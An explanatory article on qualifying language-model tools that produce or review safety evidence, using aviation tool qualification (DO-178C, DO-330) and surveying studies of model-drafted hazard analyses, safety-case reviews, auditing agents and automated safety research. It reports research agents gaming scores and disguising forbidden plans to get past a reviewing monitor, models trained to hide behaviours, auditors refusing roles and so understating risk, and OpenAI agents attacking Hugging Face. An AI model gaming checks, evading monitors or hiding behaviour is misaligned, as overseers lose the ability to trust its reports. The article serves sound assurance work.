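# Qualifying AI tools used to produce or review safety evidence

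## What is tool qualification, and why would an AI tool need it?

Tool qualification is the process of showing that a software tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it removes, reduces or automates. Engineers do this in fields where a software fault can kill people. For example, an aircraft maker may use one program to generate flight-control code and another to check it. If no engineer repeats that work by hand, someone has to show that the programs can be relied on. The definition follows DO-178C, aviation's guidance document for airborne software. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool.

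AI developers now give language models similar work. The models draft hazard analyses, grade tests and look for flaws in safety arguments, and people then cite the results as evidence that another system is safe. An AI evidence tool is a tool built on a language model that produces or reviews such material. Aviation engineers wrote their rules for ordinary software, so it is unclear how much of their practice applies to AI evidence tools.

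### Safety cases and their evidence

Safety evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The common definition adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but Holloway and Graydon sensibly leave those adjectives out because a bad safety case is still a safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that standards and regulations call for safety cases in the car industry, railway signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any desired property, including safety.

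Safety cases are a recent practice in AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training, so the proposal applied even before a model had any users. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate as nascent.

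Suppose a developer has put a new frontier model through 10,000 tests and kept a transcript of everything the model wrote and did in each one. The developer's *claim* (Holloway and Graydon prefer "conclusion") is that the model did nothing dangerous. The *evidence* is how many transcripts somebody read and in how many of them the reader found dangerous behaviour. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, presumably because the tests covered the situations that matter and a reader would have noticed anything wrong. The case also relies on *assumptions* that it doesn't argue for, for example that the transcripts are complete.

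In this scheme, the argument ends at evidence, which Holloway and Graydon define as a premise that identifies known facts and needs no further argument. That definition works well enough for a mathematical theorem or a logged test result, but less well when a tool has reviewed the material. If the evidence is "Screening of 10,000 transcripts found no dangerous behaviour", the known fact is only that a program processed 10,000 files and returned no confirmed problem. Drawing a conclusion about the model's behaviour requires a further premise, that the program would have detected dangerous behaviour in the transcripts.

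In 2011, researchers at the universities of Virginia and York proposed splitting a safety case into a main argument about the system and a separate *confidence argument* about whether to believe the main one. Premises like this, about the reliability of a transcript reader, belong in the confidence argument. Diemert and colleagues say confidence needs assessing for the same reason, that people may have produced the evidence by untrustworthy means. They asked 19 practitioners how they assess confidence, and the most common answers were peer review, deliberately raising doubts about the argument (practitioners call these doubts "defeaters"), and comparison with checklists. The sample came from the researchers' own professional contacts, so it gives only a rough picture of the field. These methods depend mostly on careful reading and criticism, which a developer can also assign to a language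 model.

### The transcript screener

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The software usually picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers, and a different token early on can change the rest of the answer. If a model gives "flag" a probability of 60% and "pass" 40% for a borderline transcript, it will pass that transcript in about two runs out of five. A developer can set the software to always take the likeliest token, which removes most of the variation. Some usually remains, because the hardware may add up long sums in a different order depending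 on what else it is processing, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which token is likeliest when two are nearly tied.

The developer with the 10,000 transcripts could use such a model to screen them. Each prompt would contain one transcript and a list of dangerous behaviours, such as deceiving the user or trying to get out of the test environment. The model would output "flag" or "pass" with a short reason.

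The screener replaces a person's first full reading of each transcript and their decision about whether anyone needs to look further. At ten minutes per transcript, that work would take one person about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. People still design the tests, write the list of behaviours, read the transcripts the screener flags, and decide what the findings mean for the safety case. If the screener flags 150 of the 10,000 transcripts, nobody reads the other 9,850, and the claim that the model did nothing dangerous depends mostly on those.

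The definition of tool qualification requires the screener to provide at least as much confidence as human reading would have. That standard may be lower than it sounds, because people who read transcripts for months get tired and miss things. It is also hard to apply if the developer never measured how much its human readers missed, since it then has no figure to compare the tool with.

Something close to this screener is already in use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its models during training and evaluation. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to "automated investigators", which check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for things like data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. Likely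 violations of critical security boundaries go to human teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As with the screener, people review what the automated system passes to them, but OpenAI's system is meant to stop a model in the act, while the screener is meant to support a claim afterwards.

### Verifying, qualifying and certifying

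People use these three words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about AI tools comes from mixing them up.

Verifying an output means checking that particular output. If two staff members reread all 10,000 transcripts, the developer no longer needs to trust the screener, but has also saved no work. In aviation, a tool therefore needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A tool whose results play no part in showing compliance doesn't need qualification. Staff verify the screener's flags when they read the flagged transcripts, but they don't verify its passes, so qualification would have to cover the passes.

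To qualify a tool is to justify relying on it in advance, for outputs that nobody will check, within one intended use. Holloway and Graydon point to a telling detail of the paperwork: the description of what the tool is for stands in the certification plan of the airborne software, and the tool's own documentation is not where an assessor looks for it. Qualification therefore belongs to a pairing of tool and job. A second project that wants the same tool has to state its own use and show that the earlier work covers it. For the screener, the intended use would name the kind of transcript, the list of behaviours and the way the safety case will lean on the result. A developer that had qualified it on short English conversations could not simply point it at the logs of an agent that writes code for two days. (Some standards outside aviation use "qualification" for a grade of quality that a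 tool has before anyone puts it to use. That is a different idea.)

Certification is an authority's decision that a product, such as an aircraft, meets the regulations. The program that checks flight-control code does not run on the aircraft, so whether it is safe to fly is irrelevant. Similarly, qualifying the screener would not show whether the frontier model is safe, and a qualified screener might reveal that the model is dangerous.

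### Two ways for a tool to do harm

DO-178C sorts tools by the damage they can do, mainly separating those that can insert an error from those that can only fail to detect one. A program that generates flight-control code can put a fault into the aircraft, while a program that only checks the code can miss a fault that is already there.

AI evidence tools fall roughly into two groups: those that produce evidence and those that review it. A language model that drafts a hazard analysis can give a false cause for a failure or omit a hazard, and the mistake then enters the safety case. One that reviews somebody else's hazard analysis can miss a mistake already in it. The screener is a reviewer, and its characteristic failure is to pass a dangerous transcript, which is then filed with 9,850 others that nobody reads. A harmless transcript flagged by mistake takes somebody ten minutes to check and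 has no further effect, as long as false alarms are few enough for the staff to keep reading properly.

The match is only rough, because language models write prose. A screener asked to summarize its findings may write that the tested model refused every harmful request when that model did not. The reviewing tool has then inserted an error into the evidence. Ordinary checking programs have much less opportunity to insert such errors, because they return a list of rule violations or a pass.

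Aviation's stricter category covers tools that can introduce errors into the product itself, and some AI tools fit it too. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI recommended having AI agents find and repair defective training environments. A training environment is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the model learns whatever the rule rewards. An agent that botches a repair therefore changes what the next model learns, which makes it much closer to a program that generates flight-control code than to one that checks it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that people are to review the training data as well, so the agents' work would not go entirely unchecked.

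### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training

Those recommendations come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on September 28, 2026. It followed a bad summer. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Afterwards, as Help Net Security reported, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a score strengthens whatever worked.)

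In its September post, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Under these guidelines, a member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check that the contents of the case are true.

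The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the list a good one to aspire to but doubted that completing all of it would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He may well be right. For the question of tools, though, it is enough that developers have begun to write such cases. By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

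Cases like these need evidence that people cannot easily produce by hand. That same month, OpenAI brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That claim covers a very large number of records. Reading a sample can show that subversion is uncommon, but supporting the claim that it never happened requires checking every record, and at a frontier developer a language model will almost certainly do the checking. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to perform most security work before long, including defending against other models.

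A developer that wants to rely on a language model instead of human readers has to show that the model catches what those readers would have caught. At this scale, the practical ways of showing this tend to involve more language models, each of which needs the same justification. Trust therefore has to start from a check that relies on neither the tool in question nor the system under assessment.

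## What safety evidence work do language models already do, and how well?

Language models already draft and review safety documents, audit other models and carry out parts of safety research. In most studies of this work, experts judge whether the output is useful. Those judgments help if an expert will check the output anyway. But a developer that wants to rely on a model to screen transcripts needs to know what share of dangerous transcripts it would let through, and few studies measure anything like that.

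### Drafting hazard analyses and safety cases

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could hurt somebody and what would have to go wrong first. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), one of several methods, a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, the flow in a pipe rose too high or reversed. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team lists everything that controls something else in the system, then asks when it would be dangerous to give, withhold or mistime each command. Each dangerous case is called an "unsafe control action". Both methods are slow and repetitive, which makes them tempting to automate.

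*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects several early results, which were mixed. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's hazard analysis responses. Qi and colleagues tried four models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. In an STPA study by Charalampidou and colleagues, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. These figures are now dated, and none of them account for hazards the models missed. Judging by the works that *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites, the wider literature now includes safety requirements and test scenarios for self-driving cars and failure analysis in radiation oncology, and much of it also leaves out missed hazards.

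*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent test from the car industry, comes closer to counting misses. It uses 3,000 cases from real automotive projects in which certified engineers had assessed the possible consequences of a car delivering drive force that nobody requested. Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are. An event that needs no ASIL is labelled QM, for ordinary quality management.

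Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described each hazard and then supplied the ratings, with three solved examples in the prompt. A grading model, which Wu and colleagues had compared with certified engineers on 180 outputs, scored the descriptions above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for naming who was at risk. But the best score for getting the causal chain right was 0.200, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the models generally described hazardous events well.

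The models also did poorly at assigning integrity levels. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, and the best model scored 0.261 out of a possible 1. The F1 score for a label combines how often a model is right when it uses the label with how many of the cases that deserve the label it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

The paper's most useful measure is how often the models labelled a case QM when it had a real integrity level. An engineer who accepted such a label would drop the special safety requirements for a hazard that needs them. Across the nine models, the error rate was 14.9% when the prompt contained only examples, and 41.0% when it also told the model to write out its reasoning first. For level C, the highest in the set, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet reasoning first raised overall accuracy on the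 integrity levels for at least six of the nine models, so anyone who chose the prompt by accuracy would have chosen the worse one. Accuracy probably rose because QM is a common label in this set, so a model that uses it more freely gets more answers right while missing more of the dangerous cases.

All 3,000 cases concern one malfunction, so the figures may not hold for others. The two engineers who checked the reference answers agreed on only about 90% of them, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be defensible, though hardly enough to explain the 41% figure. Wu and colleagues recommend the models for exploring hazards and for documentation, with experts paying particular attention to the controllability ratings.

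Ordinary software can prevent some omissions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents an STPA tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. Automatic checks then look for vague wording, unverified standards and similar faults. The tool won't produce a PDF or send an email while errors remain, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

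This guarantees less than it seems to, because the language model also draws up the list of controllers and commands, and a controller it leaves out gets no slots. With models from five vendors, the tool produced from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. The count alone doesn't show whether a long list is thorough or padded.

Models can also draft the safety case itself. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes an online tool for semi-automatically managing assurance cases and mentions earlier work in which GPT-4 generated safety cases. GSN stands for Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way of drawing such a case. It shows the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) report that a 2025 comparison by Odu and colleagues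 found the models' output "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify a mission-critical system without human intervention.

Engineers who turn a model's draft hazard list into requirements rely on that draft, and their own review is the remaining check on it. Siddique argues that seeing the draft first weakens this review. An engineer who starts from the model's list tends to think in its categories, spends 60% to 70% of the available time (by Siddique's estimate) verifying its entries, and doubts hazards missing from the list. Managers who have seen a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the review.

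Suppose a system has 100 hazards, a model's draft lists 60 of them, and an engineer working alone would find 70. If the two work separately and their misses are unrelated, they find 88 between them. If the engineer reads the draft first and then notices only a quarter of what it left out, the total is 70, the same as the engineer would find alone. Siddique derives this effect of reading the draft first from a formal model and has not measured it in safety engineers. Other work provides some support, including a field experiment with 758 consultants, cited in the same paper, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The engineer could avoid the effect by doing a full analysis before looking at the draft, but that loses most of the intended labour saving.

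### Reviewing safety cases

The organization that builds a system normally reviews its safety case first, and then an authority reviews the case and decides whether to accept it (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). A case can run to hundreds of pages, and reviewers who have to search the text for the argument may comment mainly on the presentation. A model that checks the whole case equally thoroughly would help either party.

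Much of the early work had models look for defeaters, or doubts about a safety argument. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) reported initial results on two systems, where models found known defeaters and some unforeseen ones. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) studied the same task. Also in 2024, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write 172 defeaters for two real safety cases, one for an adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers marked whether each defeater named a flaw, located it in the argument and gave a reason for it, using a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable).

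Rohlinger and colleagues went back to those marks and asked how far the two reviewers agreed. They used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the reviewers gave the same mark, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer used each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the reasons in the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, so $p_o$ was 0.56. Both gave the top mark most of the time, so $p_e$ was about 0.57 and kappa was −0.024. The highest of the six kappa values was 0.442, for locating the flaw in the cruise-control case.

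It is hard to measure how well a model raises doubts when two experts can't agree on whether a doubt is a good one. Rohlinger and colleagues tried to address this by automating the assessment. They trained small text classifiers mainly on doubts ("defeaters") that the reviewers had agreed about, then tested them on 92 others that the reviewers had mostly disagreed about. They reported an average F1 of 0.84 and an improvement in agreement of about 40%.

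Both numbers are less impressive than they look. The 0.84 comes from comparing the classifier with the two reviewers jointly; against either reviewer alone, it scored between 0.43 and 0.69. Selecting defeaters because the reviewers disagreed on them guarantees very poor agreement between the reviewers (kappa was as low as −0.50), so almost any other marker would look like an improvement. The classifier also gave the top mark, a 2, in 169 of 184 judgments about flaws and reasons, while the reviewers gave it in 102 and 125. For now, a person still has to decide which of the doubts a model raises deserve an answer.

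Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for complete reviews of four published assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, including one for an infusion pump and one for part of a self-driving system. The prompts covered four criteria: whether a reader can follow the links from claims to evidence, whether the structure is well formed, whether the text is complete and unambiguous, and whether the argument stands up to criticism. The researchers used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. Two of them agreed on marking rules, and one of the two then rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5.

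DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 (lower is better) when the prompt gave step-by-step instructions and an example of a finished review. GPT-4o did worst, averaging 3.59 when the prompt had neither. Usefulness scored worse than the rest, and even DeepSeek-R1's best prompt got only 2.8 to 3.0 on three of the four criteria. One reason was that the models kept objecting to outside documents that the cases cited but the models had not been given. The models also graded the cases but barely agreed with one another, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) ranging from −0.16 to 0.15.

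Yu and colleagues could not calculate how many faults the models missed, because they had no agreed list of faults for these cases. A review can read as informative and coherent while overlooking the worst problem in the argument. However, some of the cases happened to contain faults that the researchers already knew about. The infusion pump case used the same label for different claims, and the models could consistently find at least half of these duplicate labels, but not all of them. This is a poor result, because a few lines of ordinary code would find every one.

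The models also missed some claims that had no supporting argument or evidence, which is more worrying because a review is meant to find such claims. Gemini also made the opposite mistake. It noticed two pump claims with the same label and reported that both lacked evidence, but one had it. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but showing that would require a set of cases with known faults.

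### Auditing other models

AI developers can build a set of known faults by planting the faults themselves. An auditing agent is a language model with tools for investigating another model. It holds conversations with the target, varies the circumstances and reports anything suspicious. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that such agents searched for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before its release. It also describes Petri, a framework in which an auditor model invents scenarios, simulates the tools in them and talks to the target over many turns. The developer relies on the results when deciding whether to release a model. If the agent reports a problem, people can check it by reading the conversation, but if it reports nothing, they have much less evidence to judge by.

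In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an agent succeeds. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if a separate model judged any of the guesses to be right. The agent ran 16 times on each version with each set of tools.

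The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that tried to push the target's internal activity towards honesty, which reduced it to 22.3%. Giving the agent summaries of Petri conversations lowered the rate slightly overall, to 30.9%, but helped with particular behaviours. For example, the agent uncovered a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 without.

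Success also depended heavily on how the target was trained to have the behaviour, which the averages don't show. When the target was trained on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs. When it was trained on example conversations showing the behaviour, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared if the target had also had the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which of these targets a naturally misaligned model would resemble, so it is hard to say which success rate a safety case could use. The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small and fairly old model, and a stronger one may well find more.

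All 56 targets had something to find, and the agent knew it was looking for a planted behaviour. The experiment therefore gives no false alarm rate, and an agent with ten guesses risks little by suspecting everything. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports both missed cases and false alarms. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, which someone can misuse to teach a model harmful behaviour. With all its tools, the auditor caught 56.2% of the bad cases at a threshold where it wrongly accused 1% of the harmless ones. At a threshold with no false accusations, it caught only 6.2%. A detection rate therefore means little on its own, and a developer that quotes one should also give the false alarm rate.

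An auditor can also miss harmful behavior by refusing a task. To test whether a target will help with a serious crime, the auditor has to play the criminal. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditors either refuse that role or play it too weakly to get harmful results, which makes the target look safer than it is. Similarly, the model in the transcript screener could refuse to process the most alarming transcripts, and the surrounding software must not count those refusals as passes.

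### Agents that do safety research

AI agents can also do research that safety evidence later rests on, such as finding a training method that makes a model less deceptive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score from public benchmarks. On all ten problems, the top method also beat the model without that training on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

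For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was not fair, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it was. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

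More importantly for safety evidence, the agents had a score to improve. They have no such target when a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark, and a good score on other tasks is weak evidence about that failure.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, without a numerical target. For each of two research papers that were not yet public, the agent received the central question, six days and $3,000 worth of model use. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's write-up as if it were a conference submission. The agent handled nearly all the engineering by itself, but the reviewers rejected both write-ups, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

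One reviewer objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. This would be a serious mistake in a safety case, where the claim is so often that something is absent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

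AI reviewers also criticized the agents' drafts. One reviewer, a second agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the writing agents added caveats when they should have redone the work. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. The stricter reviewer's rejections don't show that it had good judgment, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot establish how accurate the AI reviews were.

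Chen and colleagues also checked for cheating by agents, using a method much like the transcript screener. Before each training run, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and blocked methods that broke the rules. After the runs, another monitor went through the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reread every flagged record in full. This process found 39 confirmed cases of cheating, or 2.4% of attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents had imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing model.

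Chen and colleagues report that no confirmed cheat became the winning method for any problem. They don't give a miss rate for the monitor, and they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor reported 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 attempts. If it catches 80% of cheating, there were about 49 cases, and if it catches 40%, there were about 98. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires checking some of the other 1,562 records by a method that doesn't depend on the monitor.

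## How does aviation decide which tools to qualify, and what must be shown?

Aviation has had rules since 1992 for relying on a program whose results nobody rechecks. Section 12.2 of DO-178C now sets out how to decide whether a tool needs qualification and how strict the qualification must be, and DO-330 sets out what a company must then show. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) reports that the committee behind these documents wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. The European aviation regulator, EASA, accepts this method in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), but a company may propose another if it is equally safe.

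### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C contains a list of objectives, which are things the applicant (the company seeking approval) has to demonstrate. One objective is that the source code follows the project's coding standard. Qualification becomes an issue when a tool does some of this work. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, lists three questions from an FAA order:

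1. Could the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
2. Will the tool's output go without the verification that DO-178C prescribes?
3. Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate a process in DO-178C, so that the applicant uses its output to meet an objective?

The tool needs qualification only if the answer to all three questions is yes. The FAA wrote these questions for the previous edition, DO-178B, but the test is essentially the same today.

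A compiler shows how much depends on the second question. It turns source code into instructions that a computer can run, so a faulty compiler could insert an error into every program it handles. Yet compilers usually need no qualification, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), because engineers test the compiled program anyway. (The Forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, the organizations that publish DO-178C and its European twin.)

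Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* that a tool can avoid qualification only if reviews, analyses and other tools together satisfy every objective that applies to its output. For a tool that looks for errors, the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that engineers must also confirm the activity the tool took over. If a program reports three faults in some code, an engineer who confirms that all three are real has not confirmed that there are no others. Likewise, staff who read only the transcripts that the screener flagged have not confirmed that it flagged all the ones it should have.

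Under DO-178B, applicants often preferred to check a tool's output rather than qualify the tool. Kornecki saw no incentive to qualify a code generator when checking the generated code took much less effort and led to the same result. Vendors also rarely disclosed how their tools worked, so an applicant who wanted to qualify one often couldn't get the necessary design data.

### Three criteria and five levels

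DO-178B divided tools into development tools, which could insert errors, and verification tools, which could only miss them. DO-178C replaced these two types with three criteria, which Holloway and Graydon quote in full. In plainer words, they are:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates a verification process and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify eliminating or reducing some other verification or development process.
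- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, within its intended use.

The applicant combines the criterion with the level of the airborne software. Levels run from A, for software whose misbehaviour could have the worst effects on the aircraft, to E, for which DO-178C contains no objectives and tool qualification doesn't apply. Together they give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

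| What the tool does | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output is part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and its result justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

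A tool can meet criterion 2 on one project and criterion 3 on another, depending on what the applicant does with its results. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the example of engineers who generate code from a model of the software. If the code generator is qualified, they may test the model and do less verification of the generated code. The tool that tests the model then meets criterion 2, because the engineers use its results to justify doing less work on the code, which the tool did not test.

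Pothon explains the stricter treatment by comparing verification activities to filters. Applicants under DO-178C have to use several, so that one can catch an error that another lets through. An applicant who claims credit under criterion 2 removes a filter, on the grounds that the tool is thorough enough that the filter would find nothing more. For verification tools already in use, EASA lets applicants keep their old qualification process if the tool now needs TQL-5, but tells them to requalify the tool if it needs TQL-4.

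The bottom row of the table is surprisingly lenient. A tool that could miss a fatal error in Level A software needs only TQL-5, the same as a tool that checks the least critical code. This is reasonable if the other filters are still in place, but much harder to defend otherwise.

### What the applicant must show at TQL-5

Most tools are at TQL-5, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, and have to meet only 14 objectives, compared with 76 at TQL-1. Holloway and Graydon worked out how these objectives fit together by rewriting DO-330 as an assurance case. At TQL-5, the top conclusion is that the tool performs its intended function at an acceptable level of confidence. This follows from the tool's correctness with respect to its operational requirements, the document that states what the tool must do for its user. Six premises support that correctness:

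1. The applicant has identified the tool, described its intended use and determined its level.
2. The operational requirements are sufficiently detailed.
3. The operational requirements are correct.
4. The users have installed the tool properly in the environment where they will work with it.
5. The installed tool complies with its operational requirements.
6. The installed tool meets the needs of the software project.

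The fifth premise concerns verification, which compares the tool with a written document. The third and sixth concern validation, which compares the document and the tool with the actual job. Suppose a coding standard has 100 rules and somebody leaves one out of the operational requirements for a code checker. The checker can meet all its requirements and still miss every violation of that rule, and only validation would reveal the problem. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from another tool vendor, therefore recommends enough detail to show that the tool's functions and output match the work it replaces.

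Holloway and Graydon put the remaining premises in a separate argument about whether the evidence for correctness is good enough to believe. Excellent test results are weak evidence if the engineers tested a different version from the one they use. Two premises therefore concern configuration management: the applicant labels every version unambiguously, and keeps records that ensure only authorized releases of the tool reach the project. Two others concern quality assurance: an independent reviewer checks whether the work followed the approved plans, and whether the finished tool and its records conform to them.

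The Forum counts 14 premises, the last four of which concern liaison with the certification authority. The applicant and the authority have to communicate and agree in advance how the applicant will show compliance. The applicant then has to provide the evidence and examine the tool's known problems for any that undermine the operational requirements.

None of the 14 objectives concerns the tool's design or programming. The Forum calls this "a full black box approach", and Pothon confirms that an applicant can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any data from the vendor. The applicant judges the tool by what it does with known inputs in the environment where people will use it. The one partial exception is the objective about known problems, because the vendor usually knows the most about them. Pothon reports that the committee recognized this difficulty but kept the objective because a known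 problem might reduce what the applicant can safely claim.

Many vendors sell a qualification kit. LDRA's kit contains source code, test cases and expected results, and the customer runs the tests on its own installation. The customer still has to add its own project's requirements and remains responsible for showing that the tool is suitable. According to Pothon, a customer that later upgrades its workstation may only need to repeat its own part of the work. If the vendor changes the tool, somebody has to analyse which tests to run again.

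### What the higher levels add

At TQL-4, the applicant can no longer treat the tool as a black box. The tool's developer has to write a second, more detailed document, the tool requirements, and show that the tool complies with it. The operational requirements need to cover only the functions the user relies on, but the tool requirements have to cover every function, including ones this user doesn't want. The tool requirements also define error conditions, so that the tool doesn't respond to bad input with a plausible wrong answer. Tests have to cover all these requirements, and the developer needs a system for reporting problems and controlling changes.

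According to Pothon, an applicant that can't get this information can either produce the missing data itself or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the check the tool performs directly. The second option means reinstating the work the applicant had hoped to cut.

At TQL-3, assessment extends to the tool's design and source code. The developer writes low-level requirements and describes the architecture, then shows that the code matches both. Holloway and Graydon find few new claims about the tool itself at TQL-2 and none at TQL-1. Most of the added rigour at these levels comes from more thorough testing and more independence.

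Engineers measure the thoroughness of tests by how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up, sound a warning". The required coverage rises with the level:

- At TQL-3, the tests must achieve statement coverage, meaning that every statement runs at least once. One test with the aircraft low and the gear up is enough, because the warning sounds.
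- At TQL-2, they must also achieve decision coverage, so the whole condition has to come out both true and false. This takes a second test in which the warning stays silent.
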